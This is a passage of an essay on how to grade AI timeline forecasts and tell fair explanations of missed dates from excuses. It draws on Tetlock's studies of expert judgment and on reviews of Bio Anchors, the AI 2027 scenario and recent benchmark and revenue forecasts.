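The FrontierMath forecast of 40% looks almost perfect, but its accuracy must depend a lot on people who answered after OpenAI announced o3. The announcement came while the survey was open, and the model raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

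The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because OpenAI's share of the starting figure was out of date, from August 2024. Even with a better starting figure of $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents expected would have given $19.2 billion, still far short of actual revenue, which grew about 4.8-fold.

The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously. All three ratings rose, which gave the medians an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Epoch AI thinks many respondents underestimated how much AI could help people without expert training in biology.

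Todd's comparison from October 2026 covers about 18 months and several kinds of forecaster. In his assessment, superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, AI experts were closer but still too slow, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen. He included his own forecasts, made for the LEAP panel from August 2025:

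| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
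| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Four of these five rows include forecasts for the end of 2026, which Todd graded in October. Only forecasts that are too low can be proven wrong before their date, so grading early finds more of them than of forecasts that are too high. For example, Todd suspects his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue at the end of 2026 was too high, but it was still unresolved. This bias can't explain errors as large as 32% against 94%, but it could affect his conclusion about how many forecasters underestimated the pace of progress.

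Todd says he erred because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores rise. On a steady trend, a score that doubled from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20% in the same time, but he instinctively expected a rise from 10% to 12%. One mistake about the trend lowered many forecasts together, so those misses should count as a small number of errors.

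Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by this point, and he says it has not had one.

### Grading a scenario by its pace

The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by calculating how fast the world is moving on each measurable prediction compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% means on schedule, and 50% means half as fast. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%.

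This method uses interim predictions, so it can give information years before the forecast date. It can also produce a new forecast. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI automating all coding in about January 2027 and reaching superintelligence in about December 2027, which are 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the waits become 32 and 51 months, which would move the two events to late 2027 and mid-2029. At 70%, they would come in about October 2027 and early 2029, and at 90%, in about March 2027 and spring 2028.

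The calculation assumes that the ratio stays constant. The authors doubted this because they expected growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow. Including those slowdowns moved the estimate based on 65% to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation also assumes that the scenario is right about what happens once AI automates coding, but a company could hit every revenue target in the scenario on time without an intelligence explosion following.

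The overall figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If each prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median 84%. The authors instead averaged by category, which gave 58–66%, because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of progress than the other measures. Their reason is sensible, but the choice lowers the result by 10 to 25 percentage points, and they were grading their own predictions.

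Two of the measurements show how much a pace can depend on its baseline. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' model, adjusted to match the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The estimated boost AI gave to software research was behind schedule mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting size.

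A pace below 100% should also be compared with what Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, because their medians were later than the scenario's 2027. If AGI arrives in mid-2027 in the scenario, Kokotajlo's April 2025 median of 2028 corresponds to a pace of roughly 70%, and Lifland's median of 2031 to less than 40%. By this rough measure, the pace found in the first grading was close to what Kokotajlo had expected and faster than Lifland had expected. But both men's medians at the time of that grading were later than in April 2025, so their model and other evidence must have mattered more to them than this comparison.

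### From milestones to human-level AI

Some evidence suggests that accuracy on milestones carries over to forecasts of human-level AI. Levermore cites research suggesting that forecasting skill in one subject extends to others. Forecasters also show some skill on AI questions. Alexander reports an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession on both sets, but by a smaller margin on the AI questions (0.88 against 1.25 on the scoring scale used), which may have been harder.

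If researchers' dates for mathematics were decades too late because they underestimated the general pace of AI, their dates for HLMI are probably too late for the same reason. The 2023 survey's HLMI median of 2047 predates most of the progress that surprised people in 2025 and 2026.

In the survey that Epoch AI graded, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave almost no help in judging whose HLMI dates to trust.

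A forecast of human-level AI depends on both how fast the forecaster thinks AI is improving and how far they think it has to go. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Lifland's median for AGI was then about 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference is how much they think benchmarks reveal about the remaining distance, so both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about AGI.

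Real-world measures such as revenue should be a better guide than benchmarks to how far away human-level AI is, but the 421 respondents forecast them worst. The RE-Bench benchmark, for instance, has clear goals and quick feedback, unlike research inside an AI company, where many people work on a huge shared body of code. A forecaster who predicted the RE-Bench score correctly might still be wrong about when AI can replace researchers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people who expect human-level AI early predict, but become useful only as fast as people who expect it late predict. Revenue growth is evidence against his claim about usefulness, since it was faster than even a group with unusually early dates expected.

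Another obstacle is that the longest milestone forecasts to come due looked ten years ahead, whereas the 2023 survey's HLMI median was 24 years away. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. The 2016 and 2022 surveys are discouraging, because they put the same questions to the same type of expert, yet a good result on the first set of answers was a poor guide to the second. The respondents were mostly different people, so this is evidence that the profession's accuracy was unstable, but not that any individual's was.

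The date of HLMI depends on the slowest task, so early success on other tasks doesn't bring it forward. Levermore found that by 2023 AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding but more slowly in game playing and robotics. When judging an HLMI forecast, the late milestones in robotics matter more than the early one in mathematics. Mathematics is more relevant to a definition limited to mental work, such as TED-AI, which excludes physical tasks like laundry.

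Even perfectly calibrated forecasts for individual tasks would not determine the chance of HLMI by a given date. Suppose only ten tasks remain, and a forecaster correctly gives AI a 50% chance of mastering each one by 2035. If one breakthrough would solve all ten, the chance of HLMI by 2035 is 50%. If the ten are independent, it is 1 in 1,024. Judging an HLMI forecast therefore also requires asking how the forecaster thinks the remaining tasks depend on one another.

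## Telling a fair explanation from an excuse

Forecasters who miss a date usually have an explanation, and some of these explanations are correct. Rejecting them all means mistaking bad luck for bad judgment, but we can't learn anything from a miss if we accept every explanation. Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts help here because he recorded the probabilities they gave before the events and questioned them again afterwards.

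### How experts explained their failures

Tetlock's main project ran for almost twenty years. He gave experts three possible outcomes of a political or economic event, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election, and asked them to rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. Collins writes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. They barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-third chance.

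Tetlock also compared how much surprised experts changed their minds with how much Bayes' theorem required, given the odds they had stated. Experts he called foxes, who draw on many small ideas and distrust grand ones, made about 59% of the required change. Those he called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, made 19%, and in some exercises they changed their minds in the wrong direction.

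A missed median requires only a small update. Suppose a forecaster thinks their own forecast is as likely to be right as that of a sceptic who gave arrival by the same date a 2% chance. When the date passes without arrival, the forecaster should lower the probability that their own forecast was right from 50% to 34%. A forecaster who made the same fraction of the required update as the foxes did would stop at 40%, and one who made the same fraction as the hedgehogs would stop at 47%.

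Many of the experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. A forecaster who misremembers this way sees no missed forecast to explain, so anyone judging the explanation should work from the written forecast.

For *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), Tetlock followed experts' conditional forecasts of real events and examined how they defended the ones that failed. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years, and pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue, and said that it could easily have done so without Nelson Mandela and F. W. de Klerk. Experts whose forecasts failed tended to keep their confidence if they relied heavily on such defences,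 and to lower it if they did not use them. Those who had been more confident were more likely to defend their forecasts.

Tetlock was careful not to call all of these defences bias, because any of them might be true. The coup did happen, and nobody can rerun 1991 to find out how close it came to succeeding. But the experts' reactions to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, are a reason to be suspicious of such defences. Tetlock recalls in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that American liberals had feared Ronald Reagan was pushing the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives had thought it would never change. Neither side foresaw Gorbachev's reforms, yet almost everyone felt afterwards that they had been right in some way. An explanation that experts could have given whatever happened is not evidence that their forecast was good.

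### Testing the common defences

A judge can ask whether the forecaster gave the reason before the outcome, whether it leads to a new testable claim, and whether the forecaster would accept the same reason from an opponent. A fair explanation need not pass all three tests, since some events surprise everyone, but an explanation that fails all of them should not change the grade.

Some forecasters defend a missed forecast by saying that the event almost happened, as experts did with the Soviet coup. A forecaster who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 might say in 2031 that a company would have built it if its new data centre had opened on time. If so, the forecaster should give a high probability, perhaps 80%, to AGI arriving within eighteen months of the opening. If it doesn't, AGI was probably not as close as the forecaster claimed. Tetlock found that experts tended to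 accept stories about what almost happened when these supported their theories and reject them when they didn't. A forecaster who uses this defence should therefore also accept it from a sceptic who says, after AGI arrives in 2030, that it almost didn't.

Forecasters can also say that only the timing was off. Swanson (2005), in *Chimps (with training) Better at Forecasting*, quotes the New Yorker's review of Tetlock's book, which lists this among experts' usual excuses. The review's example, quoted in From the Heart of Europe's *Everyone’s an Expert*, is Bush administration loyalists who said their predictions about postwar Iraq were correct but a little early. This might be a fair answer when the date was a minor part of the prediction, but a median forecast is a claim about the date, so saying the timing was off only repeats that the forecast was wrong without explaining why.

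A forecaster can make an explanation for a missed date checkable by publishing new percentile dates. For example, the curve from Legg's 2011 interview implies a new median of about 2038 if 2028 passes without human-level AI. He would need a further reason to say 2031 or 2060 instead. If timing errors don't count against a forecaster, a sceptic who said AGI was a century away could use the same excuse when it arrived in 2035.

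An outside shock is a better excuse, at least when the forecaster named it in advance. Suppose a war cuts off the supply of advanced chips in 2028, and AGI doesn't arrive by a forecaster's median date of 2030. A forecast conditional on no such war is void, but an unconditional one should already have allowed for the possibility. Even a small yearly risk adds up. If there is a 5% chance each year of a shock large enough to delay AI substantially, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

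Blaming a missed forecast on a war that disrupted chip supplies also implies that AI was on schedule before the war and will speed up again once chips are available. Anyone assessing the forecast can check both claims. An unexpected breakthrough is also a shock, so a forecaster who uses this defence should let sceptics blame a breakthrough if AI arrives earlier than they predicted.

*Psychology and International Relations Theory* (Goldgeier and Tetlock, 2001) gives an example of the defence that a mistake was the safer one to make. In 1989 many US officials were slow to accept that Gorbachev had fundamentally changed Soviet policy. Critics saw this as a failure of judgment, but a defender could answer that trusting an enemy by mistake would have done far more harm than distrusting a former enemy.

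A forecaster might defend a missed date by saying that it is better to expect AGI too early than too late. This may be a good reason to prepare, but it isn't a reason to state a higher probability. Suppose preparing costs $1 billion and prevents a loss of $10 billion if AGI arrives. Preparing is then worthwhile at any probability above 10%, so a forecaster who thinks the probability is 20% can say so and still recommend preparing. Saying 50% would mislead anyone whose costs are different. The defence is fair if the forecaster published their honest probability and their advice separately before the date.

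It is also not obvious which error is safer. Cohen and O'Brien argue in *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* (2024) that too much pessimism can do as much harm as too much optimism. Their example is the prominent analysts who confidently predicted in 2022 that Russia would defeat Ukraine within weeks. A government that believed them would have had little reason to send weapons for a long war. Similarly, a student who expects AGI in two years may give up long training that would have been worthwhile. A sceptic can claim that expecting AGI too *late* is safer because false alarms waste money, so forecasters who made opposite mistakes can both use the excuse that they erred on the safe side.

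"I only said 50%" is a sound answer to one missed median, provided the forecaster did say 50%. It gets weaker if later percentile dates also pass without human-level AI, because the evidence in favour of a rival forecast can be at most 2 to 1 at the 50% date but can reach 10 to 1 at the 90% date. In his 2011 interview, Legg gave 2050 as his 90% date. If human-level AI has not arrived by then, his defence will be much weaker, because he gave that outcome only a 10% chance.

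A forecaster who calls a miss a coin toss can still pass the opponent test even if they would have celebrated a hit. If they are being compared with a sceptic who gave arrival a 2% chance, they can fairly claim more credit for a hit than they accept blame for a miss, because a hit would have been much stronger evidence than the miss. They can't do this when compared with a rival who gave arrival a 90% chance, because a hit would have favoured the rival.

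### Why Bio Anchors came to look too late

A judge who has only a date and an outcome is tempted to ask whether the forecast was correct instead of whether it was reasonable. Bet On It's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* quotes Tetlock on this mistake. His example is a judgment by US intelligence agencies. The political scientist Robert Jervis found that judgment both reasonable and wrong, but still held the agencies responsible for their errors. If a forecaster has published the model behind a date, a judge can check its inputs, sometimes decades before the date arrives.

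One such model is Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. It treated AGI as a matter of enough effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. Training GPT-3, then the most advanced AI, had taken about 10²³ operations. Cotra estimated the number needed for AGI by averaging several guesses, most of them based on the human brain or on evolution. She then calculated when effective compute would reach that level, and got a median in the 2050s.

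Forecasters now mostly give dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander examined why these dates differ from Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast, using John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and the price of computing, and her main error was in algorithmic progress, which she had put at 30% a year when it was about 200%.

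A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as GPT-3:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth as Cotra expected | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting one input removes nine of the ten excess years, but a tenfold error in the amount of compute AGI needs would move the date by only about one year at the actual rate of growth. Critics had focused on how strange Cotra's brain and evolution estimates were, but those estimates turned out to matter much less.

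Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from a paper on image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, which is a gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers could work directly on the image task, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a model capable of transforming the economy. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

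This is a fairly good explanation for a forecast that now looks too late. Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input, and a critic who writes as Nostalgebraist had also identified that input as weak. The correction comes from measured growth, so nobody chose it to produce a convenient date. It also leads to a new forecast of 2030, which Crox got by putting the measured values into Tom Davidson's later version of the model.

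AGI has not arrived, so we can't yet check either the old date in the 2050s or the new date of 2030 against the outcome. Alexander judges the 2050s too late partly by comparing them with current forecasts, which could also be wrong. The 2030 date also depends on the model being right about how much compute AGI needs. Alexander can't tell whether Cotra's average came out well by design or by luck.

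The explanation also doesn't excuse how narrow the forecast was. It gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges for important inputs. With a range for algorithmic progress, the model would probably have given early dates more weight, even if its median had stayed in the 2050s.

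A judge should be equally strict with the model's critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought because researchers would either succeed with existing methods or find a new approach. Alexander gives him credit for doubting the 2050s but notes that no new approach of the kind he expected had appeared, so Yudkowsky should not get credit for that part of his reasoning.

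### A 4% surprise

The AI Futures Project was surprised much sooner. After METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR had estimated a total speed-up of about two times and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. On this measure, the world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

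Less than three months earlier, the group had published forecasts from its model using different members' inputs. Even in the most aggressive forecast, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November was less than 4%.

If the estimate is right, this is much stronger evidence against the model than a missed median. An outcome with a 4% chance can count up to 25 to 1 against a model, compared with 2 to 1 for a missed median, and it falls below the usual 5% threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. The model also uses the speed-up to calculate its dates, so this result shows where to look for a mistake, whereas a missed date alone could come from an error in any of the inputs.

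The speed-up estimate is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Tadepalli doubted that AI had caused most of it. Suppose a judge starts with equal odds between the model and a rival under which a speed-up of at least 1.7 times had a 40% chance. If that speed-up certainly happened, the model's probability falls to 9%. If it certainly didn't, the probability rises to 62%. A judge who, after considering all the evidence, thinks the speed-up is 80% likely to have happened should give the model 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 62%, or about 20%. At 50%, the figure is 35%, so an uncertain surprise may be no stronger evidence against the model than a missed median.

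The surprise favours only people who expected faster progress than the model did. It doesn't help those who thought the model was too aggressive, because they presumably gave such a speed-up even less than a 4% chance.

Lifland and colleagues handled the miss well in some ways. They said the model had been wrong, looked for reasons and admitted they had reached no strong conclusions. They also made new claims that people can check soon. Their simple extrapolations of several trends, including how much of its research work Anthropic has automated, mostly put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

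One of their methods needs more caution. They ran the existing model and kept only the runs that matched the estimated speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. This is the right way to update a model if it is basically sound, but the surprise is a reason to doubt that. The method also relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model. The extrapolations are cruder, but not all of them depend on the model that failed.

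### How audiences treat a miss

Most warnings about unlikely events should be followed by nothing, even when the forecaster's probabilities are good. If someone correctly gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next five years, if it hasn't already arrived, there is still a 59% chance that it doesn't arrive in any of them. A forecaster with good probabilities and honest explanations can therefore still lose the public's trust. Many people worry that missed AGI dates will work like false alarms, so that nobody listens to a later warning that is correct.

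Experiments partly support the worry. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when it had turned out well, even though the decision-maker knew the same facts either way. In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested false alarms with a game in which players decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling players the probability of frost made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. This is encouraging for people who publish probabilities, though the players had many nights of forecasts to learn from, and AGI will arrive at most once.

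Precise forecasters can still look worse than vague ones. Once Kokotajlo had published his dates, newspapers could report, often inaccurately, that he had pushed them back. They can't mark a company wrong for saying that powerful AI "could" arrive by 2027. Brooke Gladstone, interviewing Tetlock for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, suggested that the most wrong experts tend to have the highest profiles. Tetlock answered that hedgehogs usually belong to political or theoretical movements, whose members help them find excuses. The New Yorker's reviewer thought that many pundits make predictions mainly to please their own side, in which case accuracy hardly matters to their audience.

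Audiences can reduce this incentive by giving no credit to forecasts that don't state a probability. They should also notice whether a failed forecast was too early or too late. Uncertainty about a date includes the chance that AGI comes sooner, but Alexander complains that some critics saw that Bio Anchors could be mistaken and concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

### What a new forecast should publish

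Most disputes over whether an explanation is an excuse would be easier to settle if forecasters published a few more details with their forecasts. The example below shows what an imaginary forecaster might publish at the end of 2026. It uses the LEAP panel's definition of AGI, which requires a commercially available system that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work.

| Item | Entry |
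|---|---|
| Event | A system that meets LEAP's definition of AGI goes on sale |
| Dates | 10% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033, 90% by the end of 2060 |
| Condition | Void, for hits and misses alike, if laws or treaties stop the leading US and Chinese companies from training stronger models for more than a year in total. Chance of this by the end of 2033: 15% |
| Software sign | By METR's measure, an AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. 70% by the end of 2027, 97% by the end of 2029 |
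| Business sign | An AI manages a real shop at a profit for six months without human help. 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Office sign | A large insurer settles 90% of its claims without a person reviewing them. 50% by the end of 2030 |
| Judge | Three named people, one of them a sceptic, who rule by majority within three months of each date and reopen the ruling if evidence of an earlier system appears |
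| Bet (optional) | The forecaster risks $70 to win $30 that the software sign appears by the end of 2027 |

The three signs test different parts of the forecast. If the software sign appears on time but the other two are years late, the forecaster was right about the pace of coding progress but wrong about how easily it carries over to other work. They couldn't then fairly blame a missed 2033 date on slow progress in coding. They also gave the software sign a 97% chance of appearing by the end of 2029. If it hasn't appeared by then, they should say at that point, four years before the median date, that their model is wrong.

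The condition prevents the forecasters from adding a convenient shock later, and its 15% probability shows how much of the future the forecast leaves out. The bet settles long before the median date, so it matters less that money may be worth less after AGI. But the bet tests only the software sign, so winning it would be little evidence about the 2033 date.

A 90% date of 2060 is worth recording, even though it is distant. Some of the questions Tetlock asked experts in 1988, about changes to national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons, became fully resolvable only in 2022. *Long range subjective probability* could still score the answers after 34 years, the same length of time as from the end of 2026 to the end of 2060.
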